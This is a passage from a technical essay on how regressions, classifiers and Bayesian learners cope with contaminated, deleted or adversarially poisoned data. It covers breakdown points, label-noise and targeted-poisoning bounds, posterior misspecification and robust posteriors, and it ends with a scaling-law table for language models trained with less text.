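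Deleting 101 of the 1,000 examples, even at random, also ruins this regression, because the remaining 899 cannot determine 900 coefficients. Ruining the fit therefore takes about twice as many deletions as replacements, and both numbers shrink towards one as p approaches n.

Smaller losses of data make the regression more vulnerable to contamination. Randomly deleting 100 examples lowers the breakdown point of the 900-coefficient model from 0.051 to 1/900, so one bad example is enough to break the fit. The breakdown point of the 50-coefficient model falls only from 0.476 to 0.473.

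For large n, the formula is close to (1 − p/n)/2. More data for the same model raises the breakdown point towards one half, and a larger model on the same data lowers it towards zero. If the data and the model grow in proportion, the breakdown point stays the same, so a regression with 20 examples per coefficient can have a breakdown point of about 0.475 at any size.

Software that approximates least trimmed squares may not reach this limit. Zuo fitted a line to seven points, two of them outliers. The method can withstand that many outliers, according to the formula, but a standard program for it returned the same line as ordinary least squares.

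These figures are also for whole examples, whereas real errors often affect single entries in a table. If one percent of entries are wrong at random, about 39 percent of rows with 50 entries contain an error, as do about 63 percent of rows with 100 entries. That 63 percent is above 0.451, the breakdown point for 1,000 examples and 100 coefficients. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) derives a limit on how many wrong entries a regression can tolerate if it is equivariant both in the sense above and to changes in the units of the response. A method can exceed this limit only if it lacks at least one of these two properties.

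### More parameters than examples

When p is larger than n, the formula no longer applies, because no regression-equivariant estimator exists. Some linear function of the inputs is then zero on every example. Adding it to the responses leaves the data unchanged, yet equivariance would require the estimate to change.

Models with more parameters than examples may still tolerate some bad data. Davies and Gather show that estimators that aren't equivariant can have a breakdown point of 1. One of their examples limits the least-squares slope to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of examples. No contamination can push this estimate to infinity, and with enough clean data it still finds the true slope. But an adversary could push the slope to 1,000 in a dataset of 1,000 examples, so a breakdown point of 1 doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

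Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) present a more practical method in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*. They add to least trimmed squares a penalty on coefficient size that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The breakdown point becomes (n − h + 1)/n, whatever the number of coefficients. If the method keeps the best-fitting 75 percent of examples, it can tolerate bad data in almost a quarter of them. They applied it to cancer data with 59 observations and 22,283 input variables. They also proved that the lasso, which uses the same penalty without trimming, has a breakdown point of 1/n, so a single bad example can break it.

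A model with more parameters than examples can fit every example exactly, including the wrong ones. *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) compares two ways of training such models. Interpolators use the smallest coefficients that fit every response exactly, while regularised methods allow some misfit to keep the coefficients smaller. When an adversary chooses the errors in the responses, the best guarantees for the two methods are similar.

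Random noise can hurt an interpolator much more than a well-tuned regularised method. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and only s of the p true coefficients are nonzero. The regularised method's squared error is about σ²s·log(p/s)/n, ignoring constants. If ten of a million coefficients are nonzero, that is about 0.012σ² for 10,000 examples and 0.0012σ² for 100,000. The interpolator's guaranteed error bound stays at about σ² in both cases. Both models have a million coefficients, so the difference comes from how they treat examples that don't fit.

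### Errors in many dimensions

Simple robust methods can also become less accurate as the number of unknowns grows. Taking the median of each coordinate separately makes the error floor √d times as high in d dimensions as in one. Each bad example has a value in every coordinate, so the same bad examples can shift all d medians at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total shift is √d times as large as the shift in each coordinate. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and an adversary replaces a random one percent of the examples, the floor is 0.127 in 100 dimensions and 1.27 in 10,000.

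*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) points out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, has the same weakness. Each example effectively pulls this point towards itself with the same force at any distance. In d dimensions, clean examples lie about √d from the centre. If the estimate moves a distance s from the centre, their pulls are mostly sideways to that movement and cancel, so on average they pull it back with a force of only about s/√d. A share ε of bad examples, all on one side, can therefore move the estimate by about ε√d.

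Fast methods that avoid this problem date from 2016. They rely on variance: a small share of examples can move the mean far only if those examples are extreme in a common direction, which increases the variance in that direction. To shift the mean by Δ, bad examples that make up a share ε must lie about Δ/ε away, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. With one percent contamination, a shift of 0.1 requires bad examples about 10 units away, which raises the variance from 1 to about 2.

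The algorithm finds the direction with the highest variance and removes or down-weights examples that lie far out along it. It repeats this until no direction has suspiciously high variance, then takes the mean. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, the shift that can escape detection is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) in any number of dimensions, which matches the apparent limit for fast methods mentioned earlier.

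Deletion doesn't require such methods. An adversary who deletes one percent of the examples does the most damage to the plain mean by removing those furthest out in a single direction. If the dataset is large enough for the number of dimensions, this moves the mean by 0.027, the same as in one dimension. With simple estimators, contamination can therefore become much more harmful than deletion as the number of unknowns grows.

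### Labels flipped at random

A classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns inputs to categories. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied learning from binary labels that are each flipped with probability η, independently of everything else. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents their result.

Suppose a rule is wrong on a fraction r of inputs. It disagrees with the training label if it is wrong and the label is correct, or if it is right and the label has flipped. This happens at the rate

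(1 − η)r + η(1 − r) = η + (1 − 2η)r.

If the label-flip rate η is below one half, a rule with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels. When 10 percent of labels are flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 10 percent of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 5 percent disagrees with 14 percent. So a learner with enough data can choose the best rule by picking the one that disagrees least.

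The flips make the rules harder to tell apart because they multiply the difference between the rules' rates of disagreement with the labels by 1 − 2η. The random error in measuring a rate falls as 1/√n, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. In general, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many, which makes the effective sample size n(1 − 2η)². Deleting the same share of examples at random instead leaves an effective sample size of n(1 − η).

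| Share affected | Effective size of a million examples, labels flipped | Effective size, examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960,400 | 990,000 |
| 10% | 640,000 | 900,000 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 40% | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 500,000 |

Flipping 1 percent of the labels reduces the effective sample size by about 4 percent, while deleting 1 percent reduces it by 1 percent. Neither leaves an error floor, so a little more data makes up for either. The gap widens quickly as the affected share grows, and when half the labels are flipped, they contain no information.

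The figures for flips come from guarantees, so the actual effect in a given problem may differ. The guarantees also have to be comparable. If some rule in the class is perfect, clean labels allow faster learning than the general bound Diochnos proves for noisy labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives bounds for clean and noisy labels that differ only by the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². For one classification problem, *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that no method can improve on this dependence on the flip rate.

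This factor doesn't depend on the size of the model. Learning theory measures the capacity of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with m input variables has a VC dimension of m + 1. A class with a higher VC dimension needs more examples, but label flips multiply that number by the same factor for every class.

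The result depends on every label having the same chance of flipping. Suppose rule A is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, all with reliable labels, and rule B is wrong on 3 percent of inputs, whose labels flip 40 percent of the time. A's mistakes add 2 percentage points to its disagreement with the training labels, but B's add only 0.6. A learner choosing between them would pick B, the worse rule, however much data it had. A perfect rule, if one were available, would disagree with the labels less than either. A larger model can help because a larger class of rules is more likely to contain a perfect one.

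Even an adversary can do little harm if it controls only the labels of a random share of examples. Diochnos shows that choosing which of these labels to flip makes learning no harder than flipping them all, if the share is below one half and the class of rules being learned contains a perfect one.

### An adversary who can change inputs

An adversary does lasting damage if it can change the inputs too. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary gains control of each example with probability η and can then replace both its input and its label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under this model, which is 1.01 percent when η is one percent.

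Their proof needs only two inputs. Suppose that 98.99 percent of emails are identical and have a known label, while the remaining 1.01 percent are copies of a second email that could be either spam or not. Whenever the adversary gets the chance, it inserts the second email with the wrong label. Clean copies of the second email then make up 99 percent of 1.01 percent of the data, or one percent, and false copies also make up one percent. The learner can't tell which label is right, however much data it sees, because both are equally common.

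A learner that has to commit to one label may be wrong on all 1.01 percent, but one that tosses a coin each time is wrong on only half of that. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved more generally that a learner that may randomise its predictions can get arbitrarily close to an error of ½·η/(1 − η), or 0.505 percent here, and that no learner can do better. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, but the minimum error does not depend on the VC dimension, so a larger model may need more data to reach the same minimum.

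If the adversary can choose which 1 percent of the data to replace, the lowest achievable error is 2 percent for fixed rules and 1.5 percent for randomised ones. Blanc also shows that randomised learners can reduce their error to 1 percent if they know how often each input occurs.

For fixed rules, an adversary that can delete any one percent of the data produces an error floor of one percent. It can remove every copy of an email that makes up one percent of the data, leaving the learner to guess that email's label. It can't do more than that to a learner with plenty of data and a class containing a perfect rule, because a rule that fits all the surviving examples can be wrong only where the adversary deleted the evidence, at most one percent of cases. The floors for deletion and for both kinds of replacement are therefore in almost the same proportions for fixed rules as for the bell curve.

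The adversary's freedom to choose which examples to corrupt can matter far more when the learner has limited computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) constructed learning problems in which fast algorithms can tolerate an adversary replacing a random share η of the examples, but not a share a thousand or more times smaller that the adversary chooses. The result relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and applies when the learner knows the input distribution in advance. Blanc and colleagues also proved that there is no such gap for learners that must work on any distribution.

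### An adversary who knows the test input

So far, the adversary has tried to increase the average error over all inputs. In targeted poisoning, the adversary knows which input the learner will face and changes the training data to cause a mistake on that input. The error rate is now the chance that the adversary succeeds on a randomly drawn input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that may replace any share η of the examples. If the class contains a perfect rule, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d now stands for the VC dimension.

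The method splits the training data into blocks of about 1/(7η) examples, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. With η at one percent, each block has about 15 examples, and a million examples make about 70,000 blocks. The adversary can change 10,000 examples, which affects at most one block in seven. To make the majority wrong, it needs many of the classifiers trained on untouched blocks to be wrong already. This limits the error under attack to six times the error of a classifier trained on one clean block. With the best known learner, the clean-block error is at most 7dη, so the error under attack is at most 42dη.

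Hanneke and colleagues also proved that, for some distribution of inputs, no learner can get below dη/32, up to a cap of one percent. The upper bound is 42dη, more than 1,300 times the lower one.

The lower bound comes from inputs that are each too rare to withstand the adversary. An example shows that deletion has nearly the same effect as replacement. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and 41 possible inputs. One input makes up 80 percent of the data, and the other 40 make up half a percent each, or about 50 examples apiece. Each rare input's label is independent of all the others, and the class can label the inputs in every possible way, so d is 41.

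An adversary that may delete one percent of the data can remove 100 examples. When the test input is one of the rare ones, the adversary deletes all 50 or so copies of it, so the learner has to guess the label and is wrong half the time. Rare inputs make up 20 percent of tests, so the error is about 10 percent, close to dη/4. If the adversary did not know the test input, it could delete every copy of only about two rare inputs, for an error of about half a percent. Random deletion would leave each rare input with about 49 of its 50 copies, and the learner would still know every label.

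With replacement, the adversary can target inputs up to twice as common as with deletion, because it only has to relabel half the copies to make the two labels equally frequent. In this construction, it can therefore force up to twice as much error on the best learner. The upper bound of 42dη also applies to deletion, because filling the gaps with junk turns deletion into replacement, as in the previous section. Both deletion and replacement therefore cause an error proportional to dη in the worst case.

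More data doesn't reduce dη if the share of affected examples stays fixed. If the number of affected examples stays fixed, the error bound falls as the dataset grows, but only if the model's capacity stays fixed too. If d grows in proportion to the dataset, dη doesn't change, and the same number of bad or deleted examples can do as much damage at every scale.

### When no rule is perfect

Many tasks have no perfect rule, for instance because the same input can have different correct labels. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that an adversary can do more harm in such tasks. The best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best rule in the class) is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.0001, the excess error is about 0.01, a hundred times as large as dη. Reducing the adversary's share by a factor of 100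 reduces the excess error only by a factor of 10.

The square root comes from a problem in which a learner sees many past tosses of a coin and has to predict the next one, while an adversary who knows the outcome can change one percent of the record. Without an adversary, the learner should predict tails if the coin clearly favours tails and heads if it clearly favours heads. Its chance of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 as the share of heads goes from about 40 to 60 percent. Somewhere in that range, a change of two percentage points must alter the chance by about 0.1. The adversary picks a coin with that bias. If the next toss is heads, the adversary changes a few past heads to tails, and if the next toss is tails, it does the opposite.

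A learner that doesn't randomise has to switch abruptly from tails to heads at some point, and an adversary can exploit that switch to make the learner wrong almost every time. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by having the learner choose its rule at random, favouring rules that fit the data well.

With d coins, each accounts for 1/d of the data. The adversary can use its whole budget on the coin it knows will come up, and so control a fraction dη of that coin's data. Replacing η with dη in the one-coin result gives an excess error of order √(dη). More data from the same source does not remove the problem, since Chornomaz and colleagues found distributions for which an error of this order recurs at ever larger sample sizes.

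The adversary can also delete examples here. Changing one percent of the tosses from heads to tails lowers the share of heads by one percentage point, while deleting the same number of heads lowers it by about half a point when the coin is nearly fair. Deletion therefore gives the adversary about half as much influence as changing tosses, which affects the size of the excess error but not its dependence on √(dη).

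### Does VC dimension describe neural networks?

VC dimension is a poor guide to real neural networks. A large network can fit even random labels on its training examples, so its VC dimension d is at least as large as the number of examples n. The usual error bound of about d/n is then about 1 or more, which rules nothing out, yet such networks often predict new examples well. The error formula for targeted poisoning, dη, where η is the fraction of examples the adversary changes, has the same problem. If d is 10 million and the adversary changes one example in a million, dη is 10, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

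The lower bounds are also less alarming than they look, because they only need to hold for some distribution of inputs. Diochnos describes this as a weakness of the theory, since an artificial distribution can rule out guarantees that might hold for ordinary data. In the example with 41 inputs, each rare input has just the right frequency for the adversary to erase it.

Several of the results don't depend on VC dimension, however. The factor (1 − 2η)² follows from how often a rule disagrees with flipped labels, whatever model produced it. The voting method's guarantee can also be stated without d. For any learner and any distribution, the method's error under targeted poisoning is at most six times the error of a model trained on 1/(7η) clean examples. A developer with clean data can measure that model's error.

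Suppose an adversary can replace 100 of a million training examples. Each block then has about 1,430 examples. If a network trained on that many clean examples has an error of 0.5 percent, the vote has an error of at most 3 percent under attack. With 100 million examples and the same 100 replacements, each block has about 143,000 examples, and the guarantee improves as much as the network does with the extra data. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, and developers normally train one large model on all their data.

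The argument about rare inputs also holds without d. It depends on how often a test requires a fact that appears in less than a share η of the training data and that the learner cannot infer from the rest. The birthplace of an obscure person is such a fact, but the plural of a rare word often isn't, because most plurals follow a rule. A larger model may be better at finding these rules, so it could depend on fewer rare examples even though its VC dimension is higher. Finding the rule would help it fill in a deleted plural. If an adversary had replaced the plural with a false one, the model would also have to follow the rule rather than the example.

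## A Bayesian learner whose model is wrong

The learners described so far each settle on one estimate or rule. A Bayesian learner instead spreads probability over all the settings of its model, so bad data can damage both its best guess and its confidence in that guess. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each setting a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that setting, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row. The odds were 101 to 1 against drawing the unfair coin, but ten heads are 1,024 times as likely with it as with a fair one, so the probability that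 the drawn coin is unfair rises to about 0.91.

That answer depends on the bag holding only these two kinds of coin. A model is misspecified when none of its settings match the process behind the data. Contamination makes a model misspecified unless the model allows for it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't reduce the effect of a wrong model.

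### The closest wrong answer

With n independent examples, the posterior probability of a setting θ is, for large n, roughly proportional to

π(θ) · e^(−n·D(g‖p_θ)).

Here π(θ) is the prior, g is the distribution that produced the data, and p_θ is the distribution that the setting θ predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(g(x)/p_θ(x)) over data drawn from g. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Because D is multiplied by n, a setting with even a slightly larger divergence than the closest one has negligible posterior weight by comparison as n grows. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the closest settings. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. Both results need technical conditions.

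Suppose a learner assumes that its data follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre. The true centre is 0, but each value independently has a one percent chance of being replaced by 10. With a very wide prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the mean of the n data values, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. That mean is close to 0.1, the centre that brings the learner's model closest to the contaminated distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

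With 99 clean points and one bad point at 10, a centre of 0.1 fits the data better than the true centre of 0. The log of a bell curve's density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, so moving the centre from 0 to 0.1 raises the log-likelihood of the bad point by 0.995. The move lowers the log-likelihood of the clean points by about 0.005 each, or 0.495 in total, which is less than the gain from the bad point.

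With 10,000 points the posterior's standard deviation is 0.01, so the truth lies 10 standard deviations from its centre. With a million points the truth lies 100 standard deviations away, because the learner has become far more certain of its estimate while the estimate's error has stayed the same.

If one percent of the values are missing at random instead, the posterior stays centred near 0 and is about half a percent wider than with complete data. The true value is typically about one standard deviation from the centre at every sample size. The table gives the lasting shift of the centre, divided by the posterior's standard deviation.

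| What happens to the data | Shift, 10,000 points | Shift, 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| One percent are missing at random | 0 | 0 |
| The largest one percent are missing | 2.7 | 27 |
| One percent are replaced by 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 points are replaced by 10 | 10 | 1 |

Even for the closest setting, the stated uncertainty can be wrong. The occasional 10s raise the variance of the data from 1 to 1.98, so the sample mean has a standard deviation of about 1.41/√n, while the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n. As a result, a 95 percent interval contains the closest setting only about 84 percent of the time. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports that the intervals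 can also be too wide. A learner that also estimated the variance would correct the 84 percent coverage, but with 10,000 points its estimate of the mean would still be about 7 standard deviations from the truth.

### When a learner can ignore the gaps

*Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf, 2025) describes two conditions, given by Donald Rubin in 1976, under which a learner can ignore why values are missing. First, the data must be missing at random, meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed values. Second, the parameters of the missingness process must be distinct from those of the data. For a Bayesian, this means that the two sets of parameters are independent under the prior.

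Let θ be the settings for the data, φ the settings for the missingness process, and m the pattern of gaps. Normally, a learner would have to average the chance of this pattern over every value that the gaps might hide. If the data are missing at random, that chance is the same for all of them, and the likelihood splits in two:

p(x_seen, m | θ, φ) = p(x_seen | θ) · p(m | x_seen, φ).

The second factor doesn't contain θ, so with independent priors it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. The learner gets the same posterior for θ whether or not it knows how the gaps arose.

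If only the second condition fails, ignoring the gaps mostly wastes information. Suppose that when the true average rate is high, a particle counter overheats and loses more readings, regardless of their values. Many gaps are then evidence of a high rate. A learner that ignores them loses that evidence, but the surviving readings aren't misleading.

Violating the first condition is worse. If the largest one percent of values from the bell curve are missing, a learner that ignores this centres its posterior on −0.027, and more data again makes it more certain of the wrong answer. A learner that knows the cutoff above which values are missing can correct the likelihood by dividing each density by the probability of a value falling below the cutoff. Its model is then right, and its posterior centres on the truth with a standard deviation only about 4 percent larger than with complete data. But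 it is hard to know how values go missing, and according to Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf, one cannot test from the observed data whether they are missing at random.

Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf also studied maximum likelihood, the non-Bayesian counterpart of this learner, which picks the setting that makes the observed data most probable. In one dimension, it tolerates some departure from random missingness but has no such protection against contamination. They propose an alternative that compares the predicted and observed distributions using a similarity measure that limits each point's influence. Its error bound has separate terms for a wrong data model and for non-random missingness.

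### A regression confused by easy examples

The posterior may take a very long time to reach the closest setting. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) ran regressions where the response was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. The learner wasn't given the number of inputs that mattered, so it averaged over models that used the first 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to 50 or 100 inputs.

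In the misspecified version, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a fair coin for each example. On heads, they set all the inputs and the response to zero. On tails, they generated an ordinary example but doubled the variance of its noise, which kept the average noise variance the same. About half the examples lay exactly on the correct regression function. The model was wrong only in that its noise variance was the same for all inputs.

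Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. With a correct model, standard Bayes predicted well and found the four relevant inputs, and adding 50 irrelevant candidates made almost no difference. With the easy examples, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. Its predictions were poor, with larger errors than it implied. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited candidates, but their experiments can't prove this.

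In a related experiment with 100 examples, deleting the easy half, which didn't fit the model's assumptions, restored good predictions. The easy examples weren't false, however, since they agreed with the rule the learner was supposed to find. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen", and the effect was smaller when the easy examples lay near zero instead of exactly on it. Several standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with the same data, so the failure isn't limited to Bayesian methods.

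Averaging causes the problem. When every input is zero, the coefficients on the inputs have no effect, so complex models with very different coefficients all make nearly the same prediction, but they disagree elsewhere. Their averaged prediction is therefore narrow at zero and wide everywhere else, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model does. Bayes' rule gives more weight to predictions that assign the data higher probability, so the posterior keeps favouring these complex models even though the line they produce together is bad. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, likewise reports simulations in which the posterior approached the best mixture of settings rather than the best single setting.

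Misspecification can slow learning in much simpler models too. In another of Grünwald and van Ommen's examples, a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the learner considers only 20 and 80 percent. Although 80 percent is closer to the truth, after 50 tosses there is still about a 10 percent chance that heads don't outnumber tails, which would leave the learner no reason to prefer 80 percent over 20. If the coin landed heads 80 percent of the time, that chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

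### Can a tiny change to the model reverse the conclusion?

Owhadi and colleagues proved that two Bayesian learners with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it they have, if the data are continuous and recorded finely enough. They called this sensitivity of the posterior to tiny changes in the model "brittleness". Two models are almost identical in this sense if, for each setting, the total variation distance between their predicted distributions is tiny.

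In one of their examples, the learner must estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. Under an ordinary model with a setting θ between 0 and 1, the posterior estimate is 0.5. A second model is the same except that, for every θ below 0.999, the density in a narrow gap around 0.5 is a billionth of its usual height. The observation is then much more likely under settings above 0.999, which have means close to 1, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Narrowing the gap brings the models closer together without changing the result, as long as the gap stays wider than the precision of the measurement.

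Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, reply that nobody could place such a gap without first seeing the data. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26 when the true value is 0.30. Cutting gaps at those four points for every setting below 0.99 moves the estimate almost to 1. Under a setting of 0.99, the chance of four values as low as these is about 10⁻³⁸. They argue that a statistician would immediately reject such a model, so it is weak evidence about robustness in practice.

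Owhadi and colleagues answer that Bayesian sensitivity analysis always involves finding the worst model given the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also tried excluding models that make the data very improbable. Here the learner estimates the chance that a value exceeds 0.75, and every candidate distribution must give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. The highest estimate the permitted priors allow is 0.5 before the learner sees any data, and afterwards it is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. If α is 1, the estimate can't be manipulated, but the learner learns nothing, because the data are equally probable under every candidate.

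More data makes this worse if the limit applies to each data point separately. With a factor of γ per point, the highest estimate from n points is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). For γ = 1.1, that is 0.87 with 10 points and 0.9999 with 50.

Whether Bayesian inference is stable depends on how changes in the model are measured. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) compares the likelihoods that two models give to the observed data. By that measure, removing a model's probability around the observation is a large change, and small changes affect the posterior at most in proportion to their size. But the effect of a given change grows as the data become more informative. With the earlier clean bell-curve data and a standard normal prior, moving one percent of the prior's probability to a single point at the data's mean puts about half the posterior probability on that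 point after 10,000 observations, and about 91 percent after a million.

Brittleness also has limits. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that it appears as the resolution of the data becomes infinitely fine. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) adds that inference is robust if the class of priors is finite-dimensional, but brittle if an analyst has fixed only finitely many features of the prior. For contaminated data, the point at 10 is a more practical worry than brittleness, because it distorts the results of an ordinary model that nobody has tuned to the observations.

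### Trusting the data less

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, which gives a tempered posterior. In the bell-curve example, this is like having wn examples instead of n. With w = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the truth is 3.2 standard deviations from the posterior's centre, rather than 10. With a million examples, it is 32 standard deviations away. A fixed w therefore only delays the overconfidence, and the posterior's centre stays near 0.1.

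Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the power from the data. For each candidate power, it predicts every example from the earlier ones and records the average loss of the individual settings rather than the loss of their averaged prediction, so complex models that predict badly individually no longer gain from being averaged. In the experiment with 100 examples, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many examples as with a correct model, as one would expect if half the examples were uninformative. With SafeBayes, the easy examples therefore did little more harm than missing ones.

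Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, let the power shrink as the dataset grows. Their coarsened posterior doesn't assume that the observed data came from the model. It assumes only that they are close to some ideal data that did, with an unknown distance whose expected size is 1/α. This is approximately the same as using the power 1/(1 + n/α), which gives an effective sample size of

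1/(1/n + 1/α).

However large n becomes, this never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair when recording errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02, so they set α = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but errors raise the recorded share to 0.51, and the learner starts with even odds between "fair" and "any other bias". The standard posterior probability that the coin is fair is about 0.92 after 10,000 tosses, but less than one in a million after 100,000. The coarsened posterior probability stays at about 0.96. If the recorded share is instead 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability of a fair coin falls to about 0.003, so the method can still reject a wrong hypothesis.

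For the bell curve with one percent of values at 10, an α of 100 keeps the posterior's standard deviation at about 0.1 or more, so the truth stays within about one standard deviation. The learner's confidence is now reasonable, but its estimate is no better, and it would learn no more from a million clean points than from 100. Scale then also stops helping with missing data, because losing 99 percent of a million points at random would reduce the effective sample size only from 99.99 to 99.0.

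The user also has to choose α. If contamination is milder than expected, the posterior is needlessly vague. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that finding a suitable value can take dozens of runs of a computationally intensive sampling algorithm. In their experiments coarsening was often robust, but it failed in some simple cases, and it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

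### Turning contamination into missing data

A learner can improve the estimate itself by allowing for outliers in its model. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) lists the classical options, which include distributions with heavier tails and an explicit component for contamination. Suppose the learner assumes that 99 percent of values come from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre, and one percent from a very wide bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If the narrow curve is centred on 0, the probability that a value of 10 came from it is less than one in a billion billion, so the value has almost no influence on the estimated centre. The posterior is nearly the same as if the bad one percent had been missing at random, and more data brings it closer to the truth.

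This works only for values that look wrong. Under the same model, a false value of 2 has only about a 0.7 percent probability of being an outlier, because genuine values of 2 are common. If one percent of the data are false 2s, they shift the estimated centre by about 0.02, which is 2 standard deviations with 10,000 points and 20 with a million. The most harmful false values lie about 3 from the centre, far enough to shift the estimate a lot but near enough to seem genuine. If these make up one percent of the data, they shift the estimate by about 0.028, a little over twice the error floor of 0.0127 that applies to every estimator under Huber's model. The richer model removes most of the damage from extreme values, but it still has an error floor.

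*Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) finds the same dependence on distance. It proves that a learner can identify exactly which examples are clean, with probability approaching one, even if a fixed share are contaminated. But the proof requires the contamination to move away faster than the square of the sample size, which for 1,000 examples means distances above about a million.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, estimate the contaminated share without describing the outliers. In one version of their method, the learner calculates the average height of the fitted curve at the observed points. For clean data from a bell curve with variance 1, this average is 0.282. If one percent of the points are at 10, where the height is practically zero, the average falls by one percent, which is their share. If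 they are at 2, where the height is 0.054, the estimated share is 0.81 percent. If they are at 1, it is 0.14 percent, so the learner misses most of the contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that this overlap between the outliers and the fitted curve also controls the remaining bias in the estimated parameters.

Other methods keep the original model but replace the log-likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of surprising points. Jewson explains that the log-likelihood has no such limit, because a point's penalty grows without bound as its predicted probability approaches zero. In the experiments in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026), one of these alternative methods stayed stable as the contaminated share rose, while standard Bayes deteriorated rapidly. One test estimated the upper endpoint of a range from values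 spread evenly below it, where a single false value of 10 makes standard Bayes rule out every endpoint below 10.

So a richer model doesn't always help. Extra inputs made Grünwald and van Ommen's learner worse, but the bell-curve learner becomes much more accurate with a better description of the errors. That description has to capture how bad examples differ from good ones, either in their values or in something recorded with them, such as a label for their source. If the model correctly described the false values as a second bell curve of the same width, the learner could estimate both centres and eventually remove the shift, even though a value of 1 could still have come from either curve. If the learner has no information about the false values, it can't get below Huber's floor.

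## Language models trained with less text or with a subject left out

A language model's corpus may lack some documents by chance, or it may lack a whole subject because few people wrote about it or because the developer removed it. Chance losses do little harm, and a larger model or a second training pass over the remaining text can make up for most of them. The loss of a subject is harder to repair, and how much of the subject a model can still infer depends on what the rest of the text implies.

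### Text lost at random

The pretraining law from the first section predicts how much a model's loss rises when text is removed at random. It gives the loss in nats, and an increase of 0.01 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 1 percent less probability. Suppose a developer has 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model, or 20 tokens per parameter. Removing some of them at random raises only the data penalty, B/D^β. The table gives the increase under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones.

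| Constants | Data penalty, full corpus | Added by losing 1% | Added by losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (B = 410.7, β = 0.28) | 0.261 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| Corrected (B = 2,085.43, β = 0.3658) | 0.139 | 0.0005 | 0.040 |

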